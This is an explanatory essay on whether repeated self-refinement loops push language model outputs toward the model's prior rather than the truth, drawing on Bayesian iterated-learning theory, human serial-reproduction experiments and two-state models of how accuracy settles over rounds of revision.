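# Do repeated self-refinement loops pull language model outputs toward priors rather than truth?

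## What a refinement loop does, and what "prior" and "truth" mean here

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using learned probabilities for what comes next. In a refinement loop, the same model or another one repeatedly criticizes and revises the output. People use these loops on code, summaries, scientific prose and answers to questions, hoping that each round will remove some mistakes.

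Psychologists have long studied a similar procedure in humans. In experiments published in 1932, Frederic Bartlett had people redraw an Egyptian hieroglyph from memory, each working from the previous person's drawing, and over the chain an owl became a cat. Bartlett concluded that cultural expectations influence what people remember and that passing the drawing along exaggerates the effect (Xu and Griffiths, 2010, *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*). A language model that revises its own work might correct its errors, or its output might drift as the drawings did.

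### One round, step by step

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the loop its standard form. A single model does three jobs, each under a different prompt, with no further training. The model might be asked, for example, "What is the capital of Nigeria?"

1. **Draft.** The model receives the question and answers "Lagos".
2. **Critique.** The model receives the question and the draft, and writes feedback. Madaan and colleagues prompted for feedback that points to particular words and proposes a particular change. "Lagos is the largest city, but the capital moved in 1991; name the new one" would qualify. "Improve the accuracy" would not.
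3. **Revision.** The model receives the question again, together with every earlier draft and critique, and answers "Abuja".

In symbols, with x for the question, y for a draft, f for feedback and M for the model:

f(t) = M(x, y(t))

y(t+1) = M(x, y(0), f(0), …, y(t), f(t))

Critique and revision alternate until the feedback contains a stop signal or the loop reaches a limit, which was four rounds in the original experiments. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the method among the established ways of using extra computation on an answer, and mentions that the loop can also stop when quality levels off. If the stop signal comes from the model itself and the model judges "Lagos" correct, the loop ends without fixing the error.

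A mistaken critique can also lead the model to change a correct "Abuja" to "Lagos". *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts revisions into four outcomes: wrong to right, right to wrong, right both times and wrong both times. Overall accuracy can stay almost the same even when many answers change. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 35.0% before revision and 34.5% after it, although 12.75% of all answers went from wrong to right and 13.25% went from right to wrong. One round of revision therefore had about a 20% chance of turning a wrong answer right (the improvement probability) and about a 38% chance of turning a right answer wrong (the degradation probability).

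### Kinds of loop

Self-Refine is a source-retaining loop because every round includes the original question. Other loops are output-only. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text and an instruction, such as to rephrase it without changing its meaning. They passed the result to a fresh instance with the same instruction, and continued for 50 generations. If the third generation drops a date, later generations can only guess it, because they never see the original text.

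Some loops fall in between. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times. In each round, the model received the paper's title and the latest version of the abstract, but not the first version.

Loops also differ in where the feedback on a draft comes from. In intrinsic self-correction, the model relies only on its own judgement. External feedback adds something the model did not produce, such as the result of testing a program, an encyclopaedia entry for the capital of Nigeria, or a person's comment. In *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) express feedback as a function of the current output and an external signal. Without an external signal, the only new input in each round is the randomness of the model's word choice. Stav and colleagues conclude that an improvement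 which depended on external feedback does not show that the model can find its own mistakes.

A chain of fifty "agents" that all run on one model is the same process as one model rewriting its latest output fifty times, because a fresh copy with no record of earlier rounds has the same probabilities as the copy before it. The process changes when the models differ, because each has its own tendencies. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, alternated between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that some sentences still came back word for word.

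### Bayes' rule

The word "prior" comes from Bayes' rule, which states how a rational learner should combine earlier beliefs with new evidence. The prior, P(h), is the probability the learner gives to a hypothesis h before seeing the evidence at hand. The likelihood, P(d|h), is the probability of the evidence d if h is true. The posterior, P(h|d), is the probability of h once the evidence is in:

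P(h|d) = P(d|h) × P(h) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

Suppose a learner tries to work out Nigeria's capital from a stranger's note that reads "Lagos". Before reading the note, the learner gives Abuja a probability of 80% and Lagos 20%. The learner also thinks strangers would write "Lagos" 90% of the time if Lagos were the capital, and 30% of the time if Abuja were, since people often take the largest city for the capital. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching chance of seeing "Lagos" gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for Abuja and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for Lagos. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives a posterior of 57% for Abuja and 43% for Lagos. The learner still favors Abuja, but much less strongly. If strangers were equally likely to write "Lagos" in both cases, the note would carry no information about the capital, and the learner would stay at 80% for Abuja.

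### Markov chains and where they settle

Bayes' rule describes a single step. Most of the literature models repeated steps as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. An output-only loop is a Markov chain because the next text depends only on the current text and a fixed instruction.

Suppose a loop holds either "Lagos" or "Abuja". In each round, "Lagos" has a 30% chance of becoming "Abuja", and "Abuja" has a 10% chance of becoming "Lagos". If a hundred such loops start at "Lagos", on average 30 hold "Abuja" after one round, 48 after two and 59 after three. If another hundred start at "Abuja", the averages are 90, 84 and 80. Both averages approach 75, where they would stay because the loops that leave "Abuja" in each round balance the loops that arrive. This long-run spread is called the stationary distribution. *Language Evolution by Iterated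 Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives it as a simple ratio for two states, which here is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1). The ratio depends only on the two chances of switching, not on the starting draft or the truth. If the two chances were swapped, the loops would settle at 25% "Abuja", regardless of which answer is correct.

Much of the worry about refinement loops comes from a theorem in the same paper. When every learner in a chain applies Bayes' rule and samples its answer from the posterior, the stationary distribution over answers is the learners' prior.

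However, some chains remain dependent on their starting point. Griffiths and Kalish warn of "sinks", states that a chain enters and never leaves. If a chain has two sinks, the starting point affects which one it ends up in. A chain can also cycle. Geng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, repeatedly rephrase "We begin with a prologue", always choosing the most probable next word. The model alternated between "We start with a prologue" and the original sentence. The researchers point out that a language model in a loop is not guaranteed to have a single resting distribution.

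A source-retaining loop calls for one adjustment. The question stays fixed while the drafts change, so each question has its own chain and its own long-run behaviour. Such a loop may lose all trace of its first draft and still depend heavily on the question. (Where the model also sees the full history, as in Self-Refine, the "present state" has to include that history.)

### Three things called a model's "prior"

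Researchers use the word for at least three different things, and a loop could end up at any of them.

In the strict sense, a prior is what the model expects before it has the particulars of a case. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ask whether a model estimating a man's lifespan uses only the description it receives or also general knowledge of how long men live. The prior is that general knowledge, written as a probability distribution over lifespans.

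A model's default answer distribution is the spread of answers it gives when asked the same question afresh many times, with no earlier draft in view. For example, 80 of 100 answers might be "Abuja" and 20 "Lagos". People often call this a prior too, but in Bayesian terms it is closer to a posterior, because the question has already served as evidence. In the lifespan case, a sensible prior includes many men who die at 70, but a sensible distribution of answers to "This man is 85; how long will he live in total?" includes none.

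"Preferred style" here means wording that the model tends to leave alone when told to improve a text. In the experiment by Wu, Xu and colleagues, with random variation in word choice set to its minimum, the first revision changed about 6% of an abstract and the tenth changed about 0.03%. They describe the end point as a "model-preferred" form of the text. A text can reach that form without any of its claims changing.

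How bad a drift is depends on which prior the loop moves toward. If it drifts to the default answer distribution, its computation is wasted, because a single fresh attempt would have done as well. Drifting to the background expectation is much worse, because the output no longer reflects the question. Drift in style may only reduce variety. Perez and colleagues avoid the word "prior" and write instead about attractors, which are outputs that a chain moves toward from many starting points. They do so partly because they doubt that language models have priors in the way humans do. Their caution is reasonable, because an attractor can be observed, but showing that it is also a prior takes further evidence.

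### What "truth" means for different tasks

An arithmetic problem has one correct answer, such as 408 for 17 × 24. A factual claim is true if it matches the world, usually at a particular date. For example, "Lagos is the capital of Nigeria" was true in 1990 but is false now.

A rewrite is judged against its source text rather than against the world, so a faithful paraphrase of a mistaken paragraph keeps the mistake. If a refinement loop corrects the mistake without marking the change, the output becomes more accurate but less faithful, and someone who measures only accuracy or only faithfulness will misread what the loop did.

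The facts in an essay can be true or false, but its structure, emphasis and tone can only be better or worse to some reader. In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues measured mathematics by problems solved, constrained writing by required words included, and dialogue by which of two replies people preferred. A higher dialogue score means that people liked the replies more, which doesn't establish that the replies were more accurate.

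Wu, Xu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compare three versions of ten abstracts. It chose the tenth revision every time and gave full marks for technical fidelity throughout. This is fair evidence that the meaning survived, but weaker evidence that the prose improved, since one language model may favor the same style as another.

When no answer is clearly right, a loop can also keep changing the output without improving it. Stav and colleagues saw this in Codenames, a game where one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

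### Telling a pull from an accumulation of errors

A loop can move away from the truth without moving toward anything. Copying errors pile up in any long chain, and a text that has changed a great deal may only have wandered. Xu and Griffiths have a model of human memory that makes the difference precise. People in their experiments saw a drawing of a fish for half a second and then reproduced its width. The model treats each reproduction as a compromise:

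next width = λ × (width just seen) + (1 − λ) × (mean of the prior) + random error

λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much people trust what they saw. When λ is 1, the prior has no effect, so the average stays where it began while errors add up each round and the spread keeps growing. When λ is below 1, the chain moves toward the prior. This difference produces three observable signs.

**The changes tend to go in a consistent direction.** If copying errors were purely random, a fish would be as likely to grow as to shrink. Xu and Griffiths found that for every extra centimetre of width in the fish on screen, the error in the copy shifted downward by about a third of a centimetre, so wide fish tended to shrink and narrow fish tended to grow. A consistent direction is weak evidence of a prior on its own, because it can have other causes, such as a cap on output length that shortens every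 long text.

**Chains with different starting points converge.** In a second experiment, each participant unknowingly reproduced their own earlier responses in three chains that began at 2.63, 4.19 and 5.76 cm. For most people, the chains met after about 20 trials. Xu and Griffiths excluded participants whose chains failed to meet, which would be a serious flaw if there had been many, but all the exclusion rules together removed only 6 of 46 people.

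Perez and colleagues test language models for the same sign by fitting a line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its positivity, from that property of the initial text. A slope near one means the chain has preserved the property, while a slope near zero means its initial value has no effect on its final value.

Wu, Yu and Yin stress that watching a single chain settle down is not enough to show a common end point; that requires refining several different drafts and checking whether they grow more alike. The shrinking edits to the abstracts therefore show that GPT-5.5 stops changing a text, but not that different drafts of one abstract would end up the same. There may also be a small set of common end points instead of one. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* describes loops that repeatedly turn text into a picture and back into text.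 According to *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), 700 such runs ended in 12 dominant motifs.

**The end point matches a prior measured separately.** This sign matters most because without it the argument is circular: any end point could be called the prior. Xu and Griffiths installed the prior themselves by training one group on farmed fish with an average width of 3.66 cm and another on fish averaging 4.72 cm. After 18 people, the chains averaged 3.20 cm and 3.68 cm. The match was only partial, even in an experiment designed for this purpose. The group trained on wider fish still produced the higher average, but both averages were too low and the gap between them was much smaller than in training. Xu and Griffiths suspected that people already expected narrower fish, and a further experiment without training showed such a bias.

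Nobody can install a prior in a language model so neatly, but researchers can still check whether a chain recovers the model's prior. Zhu and Griffiths used the distribution that their chains reached with OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict the model's judgements of cause and effect in separate questions. The results weakly supported a match. For causes that produce an effect, the distribution's typical error was 0.19, against 0.21 for a prior that treats all strengths of cause as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, its error was slightly higher than the uniform prior's, 0.27 against 0.26, though its predictions correlated better with the model's answers.

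For the capital of Nigeria, the full test would start some loops from "Lagos" and others from "Abuja", then compare their final answers with a hundred fresh answers to the question alone. All three signs could appear in loops that end at "Abuja", because they indicate a pull, which can lead to the right answer.

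## The case that loops converge to priors

The case for drift toward priors starts from Griffiths and Kalish's theorem that chains of Bayesian learners converge to their prior. Psychologists have tested its prediction on people, and computer scientists have extended it to language models. In its strongest form, the argument implies that a model can lose a correct answer in a loop even when it reasons well in every round.

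### Why the chain settles at the prior

Griffiths and Kalish wanted to explain why human languages share so many features. In their model of iterated learning, each learner hears some sentences, infers which language produced them, and produces new sentences for the next learner. The language is the hypothesis and the sentences are the data. In a refinement loop, the current draft would be the data, and the answer the model infers to be correct would be the hypothesis.

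Each generation takes two random steps. A learner who sees data d adopts hypothesis i with its posterior probability, P(i|d). The learner then produces new data d with probability P(d|i). The next learner never sees the hypothesis itself, so the chance of moving from hypothesis j to hypothesis i is a sum over everything a learner who holds j might produce:

Q(i, j) = the sum, over all d, of P(i|d) × P(d|j)

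These chances, one for each pair of hypotheses, make up the chain's transition matrix. To show that the prior is a stationary distribution, suppose the current learner holds each hypothesis j with its prior probability, P(j).

1. The chance that this learner produces d is the sum of P(d|j) × P(j) over all hypotheses. That sum is P(d), the quantity that Bayes' rule divides by.
2. The next learner therefore sees d with probability P(d), and then adopts i with probability P(i|d), which by Bayes' rule equals P(d|i) × P(i) ÷ P(d).
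3. Multiplying the two cancels P(d) and leaves P(d|i) × P(i).
4. Summing over all d leaves P(i), because the probabilities of everything that i could produce add up to 1.

So the next learner also holds each hypothesis with its prior probability, as does every later learner. A chain that starts from a different distribution approaches this same one, as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not cycle. The first learner's data do not affect the end point. Griffiths and Kalish give the intuition that the first data are a single piece of information, while the prior acts again in every generation.

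They also recognized that a chain of learners who sample from their posteriors is a Gibbs sampler, a statistical method for drawing random samples from a distribution over several quantities when sampling them all at once is too hard. The sampler redraws one quantity at a time, given the current values of the others, and in the long run its samples follow the target distribution. Here the quantities are a hypothesis and some data, and the target is P(h) × P(d|h), which amounts to picking a hypothesis from the prior and then data from that hypothesis. Each learner redraws the hypothesis given the data, then redraws the data given the hypothesis when it produces output. Statisticians who use the method to learn about the world hold their observations fixed, but the chain redraws its data as well, so no evidence keeps the samples away from the prior.

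### A worked example

Suppose a chain of people pass on the day a museum closes. This museum closes on Tuesdays, but everyone knows that most museums close on Mondays, so each person starts with an 80% probability for Monday and 20% for Tuesday. Each person makes one remark to the next, naming the day they believe is correct with 90% probability and the other day with 10%. The first person hears from someone who knows the truth and names Tuesday with 90% probability.

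A learner who hears "Monday" compares 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for A with 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for B, and gives A a probability of 97%. A learner who hears "Tuesday" compares 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 with 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and gives A a probability of 31%. The first learner hears "Tuesday" nine times out of ten, and so adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.97, or about 37%.

By the same arithmetic, a learner taught by someone who believes A adopts A about 91% of the time. The second learner's chance of believing A is therefore 0.37 × 0.91 + 0.63 × 0.37, or about 57%. The third learner's chance is 68%, and later learners' chances approach 80%. The gap to 80% shrinks by almost half with each learner, from 43 points to 23 to 12. If the museum did close on Mondays, the chance would start at 91% and fall to the same 80%.

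Accuracy can fall along this chain even though every learner reasons soundly from a sensible prior. Suppose the prior is accurate, so 80% of museums do close on Mondays, and people run one such chain for each museum. The first learners are right about 85% of the time. Learners far down the chains are right only 68% of the time, because each of them in effect draws a day at random from the prior. They would be right 80% of the time if they ignored all remarks and always answered "Monday".

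The reliability of the remarks changes how fast the chain moves, but not where it ends. With remarks that are right 99% of the time, the chance of A reaches 37% only after ten learners. With remarks that are right 70% of the time, it is 71% for the first learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, found the same pattern in a simulation with 260 possible languages. Whether learners saw one, three or ten examples, languages appeared in proportion to their prior probability, but with ten examples some languages dominated for hundreds of generations. A refinement loop that stops after four rounds might therefore stay close to its first draft even if the theorem applied to it perfectly.

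### Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis

A learner who samples still adopts Monday 31% of the time when 69% sure of Tuesday. A learner could instead always adopt the likelier day. Language models have a roughly comparable setting, the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, although the resulting answer may not be the most probable one overall.

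When remarks are 90% reliable, a learner who hears "Tuesday" finds Tuesday more likely and adopts it, and in general every learner believes the last remark. One remark in ten is wrong, in either direction, so the chain tends toward 50% for each day, and the prior doesn't affect where it ends up.

When remarks are only 70% reliable, hearing "Tuesday" no longer leads the learner to adopt B. A scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and B scores 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the learner adopts A after hearing either day. Every learner, from the first onward, is therefore certain to settle on Monday. This happens once the error rate of the remarks exceeds 20%, the prior probability of B.

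In both cases the long-run result differs from the prior. A small change to the example shows how a weak preference can grow into a strong one. Suppose each person makes two separate remarks, each 90% reliable. If the remarks disagree, they cancel out, and the learner follows the prior and adopts A. A chain at B therefore moves to A whenever at least one remark is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. A chain at A moves to B only when both remarks are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. In the long run, 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.01) = 95% of learners believe A. The result would still be 95% if the prior for A were only 51%, because the prior only breaks ties.

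| How learners choose | Evidence passed on | Believe A after 1 learner | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the posterior | One remark, 90% reliable | 37% | 57% | 68% | 80% |
| Sample from the posterior | One remark, 70% reliable | 71% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Pick the likeliest | One remark, 90% reliable | 10% | 18% | 24% | 50% |
| Pick the likeliest | One remark, 70% reliable | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
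| Pick the likeliest | Two remarks, each 90% reliable | 19% | 34% | 46% | 95% |

When the evidence is good, learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis also preserve the truth for longer than learners who sample. In the one-remark chain, only 24% have the wrong day after three learners, compared with 68% with sampling.

In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths showed how large the exaggeration can become. Their miniature languages assigned each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as verbs fall into classes by how they form the past tense. A language was fully regular if all four meanings shared a class. The learners' prior favored regularity only slightly, making any one fully regular language about 1.7 times as probable as any one fully irregular language. The four fully regular languages together had about 2% of the prior probability,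 since there were 256 possible languages.

When learners picked the most likely language after ten examples, with a 5% error rate, the fully regular languages made up 58% of the long-run distribution. With only three examples per learner, they made up 84%. These results depended on how the prior ranked the languages, and the strength of the bias often made no difference.

In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2017) credit Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) with the general finding that such chains tend to exaggerate the prior. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes from this that a feature found in nearly every language may come from only a weak bias in learners. By the same logic, if a refinement loop ends at the same answer almost every time, the model may have only slightly preferred that answer at the start.

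Learners who sample can also overshoot the prior if they misjudge their evidence. Navarro and colleagues imagined jurors who all hear the same trial and each see the previous juror's vote. Each juror starts with a 60% leaning toward the plaintiff. The jurors treat the vote as new information, although it is based on the trial they all heard. Because they count the same evidence twice, 67% of votes go to the plaintiff in the long run. A model that treats its own earlier draft as an independent opinion would make the same mistake.

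### What happens when people form the chain

Bartlett's chains were the first evidence that something like this happens in people. According to *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, he proposed that people simplify the material, emphasize particular details, and make it fit what they already know. But Bartlett had no separate measure of what his participants expected, so he could not show that the drawings had moved toward those expectations.

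A later experiment used a task on which psychologists already knew people's bias. The participants were 288 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and guessed the height of a matching vertical bar. In 50 training trials, the computer showed the correct height after each guess. In 50 further trials it gave no feedback, and the student's guesses in those trials became the "correct" heights for the next student in the chain. The students did not know that anyone would learn from their answers.

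The first person in each chain learned one of four relationships between width and height. Eight chains started with a rising straight line, eight with a falling straight line, eight with a U-shaped curve, and eight with random pairings. Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising straight line. Three settled on a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth person. All eight chains that started with the falling line reproduced it for at least one generation, but only two of them ended on it.

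This is good evidence of a pull toward a prior, because earlier experiments had found that people guess a rising line first and learn it with the least training. It does not confirm the exact proportions that the theorem predicts. Thirty-two chains of nine people are too few to tell whether falling lines make up, say, 5% or 15% of the final distribution, and nobody had measured the prior that precisely.

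The result also does not show what kind of bias is at work. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* distinguishes two possibilities. Rising lines may be easier to take in and remember, or people may guess a rising line when their memory fails. Griffiths and Kalish would count both as part of the prior, because they use the term for anything that affects how much evidence a learner needs to adopt a hypothesis, including memory limits. This broad definition makes the theorem widely applicable, but it also means that a "prior" recovered from a chain need not be a belief that anyone holds.

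In *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) used the theorem to measure people's priors. If chains end at the prior, running one should reveal it. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* describes how participants in this line of work saw a few members of a category, sometimes with some non-members, and inferred the rule for membership. The inferred rule then generated the examples for the next round. The researchers counted how often people chose each kind of rule and expected simpler rules to become more common.

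Some of these chains passed from person to person, and others ran within one person, whose answer on each trial determined what that person saw on the next. The one-person version more closely resembles a model revising its own work. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors* notes that at least one iterated-learning study found largely the same biases in both designs. However, this method is a weaker test of the theorem than the experiment with bars, because it measures the prior by assuming that chains end there.

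In all of these experiments, people were trying to learn or reproduce something, whereas a refinement loop is supposed to improve it. *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* describes an experiment closer to that aim, in which 1,250 people searched for virtual technologies, each trying to improve on a solution inherited from earlier participants. The experiment had four environments, and people still converged on worse solutions in those that ran against their biases.

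### From human learners to language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They divide each generation into three phases: a new agent learns from its predecessor's output, tries out what it has learned on a task, and then produces output for its successor. The middle phase filters out hypotheses unfit for the task.

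Their Proposition 1 covers agents that share one prior and always pick the most likely hypothesis that survives the filter. Under the proposition, an agent eventually puts all its belief on a single hypothesis, which is a peak of the prior among the survivors. The proof compares the chain to expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that improves an estimate step by step to fit the data. A chain of agents has no outside data to fit, so each step can only climb toward higher prior probability. If the filter is perfect, the chain climbs to a peak among the hypotheses that pass it.

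The proposition is weaker than it may sound. The chain may stop at a local peak, a hypothesis that beats its near neighbors but not every rival. The proof also assumes that each agent passes on plenty of data, which makes the next agent copy it closely. Suppose each person in the museum example makes nine remarks, each 90% reliable, and each listener picks the likelier day. A listener will pick a different day from the speaker only when most of the remarks are wrong, which happens about once in 1,100 generations. Because that rate is the same whichever day the speaker believes, the chain spends half its time on each day in the long run, despite the 80% prior for Monday. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that too much data slows the chain down.

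Their experiments give more direct support. They used a puzzle about which objects trigger a light. The model saw a few examples and wrote a rule that labeled each object "on" if it triggers the light, "off" if it does not, or "undetermined" if the examples do not settle the matter. It then made up four new examples that followed its rule, and the next generation inferred a rule from those. With five objects there are 243 possible rules, few enough for the researchers to calculate the probability the model gave each one. Over the generations, nearly all the probability gathered on a single rule, and this happened faster at lower temperatures.

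To control the prior, Ren and colleagues biased the prompt. They renamed the fifth object "screen" and added a sentence irrelevant to the puzzle, "Turn off the screen after the experiment," which makes the words "screen" and "off" more likely to occur together. They varied the strength of the bias in six steps. The strongest version placed the sentence both before and after the examples, while the weakest placed it only after them and used "close" instead of "turn off."

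They also varied how strongly the evidence resisted the bias. In one condition, four of the five objects triggered the light, so many examples showed the light on, which made it harder for the model to conclude that the screen was off. In the other, only one object did. The screen's true status was "undetermined" in both. With one triggering object, the probability of "screen: off" converged to one at five of the six bias strengths. With four, the bias took over less readily, as the Bayesian account predicts when a prior competes with stronger evidence.

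Two features of the setup complicate the comparison with the theorem. The planted sentence stayed in the prompt, so it reinforced the bias in every generation. The conversation so far, including the first examples, also stayed in view, and the prompt told the model to fit its rule to all the examples, whereas the theorem's learners see only what the previous learner produced. The bias won with the original evidence still present, which would be more worrying if that evidence had clearly contradicted it. But when the researchers tuned their prompts, they used examples that fitted all three statuses of the fifth object equally well.

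A second experiment came closer to an output-only loop. A model received 20 acronyms, each with the words it stood for, and wrote 20 more, which became the examples for the next round. Language models tend to favor common words, so the researchers expected acronyms that are themselves common words, such as "OWL", to take over. In one run, 4 of the first 20 acronyms were common words, and after six rounds common words made up 94% of the model's output. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku reached only 34% from the same start. When 10 of the first 20 were common words, both models ended at 96%. The drift went in the predicted direction, but the starting point still mattered a great deal after six rounds.

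### The argument in full

Applied to a refinement loop, the argument runs as follows.

1. Each round works from the latest draft and a fixed instruction, and receives no new evidence about the right answer.
2. The model treats the draft as evidence about the answer and combines it with its own expectations, roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes.
3. The model judges correctly how informative the draft is.
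4. The model either samples its next answer from the resulting posterior or picks the likeliest one.
5. Every round brings the same expectations to the task.
6. The model's critique of the draft draws on those same expectations, so it adds no independent information about which drafts are right.
7. Any answer can eventually give way to any other, and the loop runs for enough rounds.
8. Therefore the first draft stops mattering. The answers come to follow the prior if the model samples, and often an exaggerated version of it if the model picks the likeliest answer.
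9. On the question at hand, the prior gives the true answer less probability than the first draft had of being right.
10. Therefore refinement makes the loop less likely to end on the true answer.

Most of the premises before the first "therefore" restate assumptions that Griffiths and Kalish list for their model. The sixth is new, because their learners never criticize anything. Ren and colleagues concede that, for this reason, Self-Refine does not fit their theory directly, and they suggest treating the critique as part of the data passed from one round to the next. That works if the critique comes from the same beliefs as the draft. But if the model can recognize a wrong answer that it could not avoid writing, the critique adds information not covered by the theorem.

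The first premise matters more to the argument than the third or fifth, because fresh evidence about the answer in every round would keep pulling the chain back toward the truth. If the third fails because the model trusts its own drafts too much, the drift can go past the prior, as it did with the jurors. If the fifth fails, the chain still settles, but Navarro and colleagues found that learners with the strongest biases have an outsized influence on where it settles.

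The proof still works when the model sees the question at every step, provided every probability in it is conditional on the question. The loop then converges to the model's default distribution of answers to that question. If 80% of a model's fresh answers are "Abuja", a long loop of this kind would also end at "Abuja" 80% of the time, whether the first draft was right or wrong.

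## The case that loops correct errors

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. People who expect loops to improve answers therefore reject the premise of the argument for drift, that a model's critique contains nothing beyond the expectations that produced the draft. If a model is better at recognizing right answers than at writing them (the generation-verification gap), it can use each round to keep good drafts and replace bad ones. In the strongest form of this view, the checks can even be poor, as long as they reject wrong drafts slightly more often than right ones and the loop runs long enough.

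### Why a weak check can be enough

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim for a simplified setting, in which a model solves a problem in steps and judges each step before moving on. If it judges a step wrong, it discards the step and tries again, as often as necessary. The model can reject a right step or accept a wrong one. Checking raises the chance of a right final answer whenever these two error rates add up to less than 100%. Judging steps by coin flip gives two error rates of 50%, which add up to exactly 100%, so any checking that beats guessing will help.

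Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checks, it gets all ten right 35% of the time. Suppose a poor checker then reviews each step, accepting 60% of right steps and 40% of wrong ones. Each attempt at a step has a 54% chance (0.9 × 0.6) of being right and accepted, and a 4% chance (0.1 × 0.4) of being wrong and accepted. If the model retries each rejected step until the checker accepts it, 93% of accepted steps (0.54 ÷ 0.58) are right, and the chance of getting all ten right rises to 49%.

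Yu and colleagues also trained very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, on multiplication and Sudoku. Checking helped these models as long as they did not reject too many correct steps.

The theorem describes an easier situation than most refinement loops. In its setting, a rejected step is discarded and cannot mislead the next attempt, whereas a refinement loop shows the model its faulty draft. The theorem's error rates also have to hold for the specific problem, and a checker that beats guessing on average may do worse than guessing on a problem where the model habitually makes the same mistake.

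### Right and wrong as two states

Two groups of researchers have modeled loops that revise a draft instead of discarding it: Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Both ignore everything about a draft except whether it is right. In each round, a wrong draft becomes right with the improvement probability, i, and a right draft becomes wrong with the degradation probability, d. If a(t) is the share of drafts that are right after t rounds, then:

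a(t+1) = a(t) × (1 − d) + (1 − a(t)) × i

The first term counts right drafts that survive the round, and the second counts wrong drafts that the round repairs. As with the Lagos and Abuja loops, accuracy settles where losses equal gains, so a × d = (1 − a) × i. Solving for a gives the long-run accuracy, L:

L = i ÷ (i + d)

Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation shows that the distance to L shrinks by the same factor, 1 − i − d, in every round:

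a(t) = L + (1 − i − d)^t × (a(0) − L)

If each round corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, accuracy approaches 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05), or 67%, and each round closes 15% of the remaining gap. The loop therefore raises the accuracy of a model that starts at 30% and lowers the accuracy of one that starts at 90%.

| Starting accuracy | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Long run |
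|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36% | 50% | 59% | 65% | 67% |
| 90% | 87% | 77% | 71% | 68% | 67% |

A round of self-refinement raises accuracy only if i ÷ d is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), where i is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, d is the chance that a right answer becomes wrong, and a is the accuracy before the round. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) and *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) derive this condition independently. At 75% accuracy, i must be more than three times d, and at 95%, more than 19 times. Good models therefore have much less to gain from a loop than poor ones, even if they are equally skilled at revision.

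### A limit that forgets the first answer

L is the stationary distribution of a two-state chain, so the optimistic and pessimistic arguments use the same mathematics, and in both the limit doesn't depend on the first answer. In the museum example, where the truth is Tuesday, i is about 9% and d is about 37%, so the limit is about 20%, which is the prior probability of Tuesday.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the final accuracy of real loops depends on their initial accuracy. They asked Meta's Llama 3 8B to answer questions again while showing it only its latest answer, and set the initial accuracy to 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Accuracy converged to the same value from every start. On free-form tasks, they planted right or wrong answers, mostly ones the model had produced itself. These tasks are a stronger test than the multiple-choice ones, where they assigned a starting probability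 to each option and the arithmetic of the model probably guarantees much of the convergence.

They also measured the two probabilities in one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves were close to the actual results in the plotted cases, which covered eight models and eight datasets but not every combination.

Losing the first answer helps when that answer is wrong. In this experiment, it improved the loops that started at 0% and worsened those that started at 100%. The two sides disagree about where the limit lies.

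For learners who follow Bayes' rule and sample their answers, the prior determines the ratio of i to d, and so determines the limit. A useful check changes that ratio. Suppose a model's new answers to a question are right 40% of the time, and in each round it either keeps its draft or discards it and writes a new answer.

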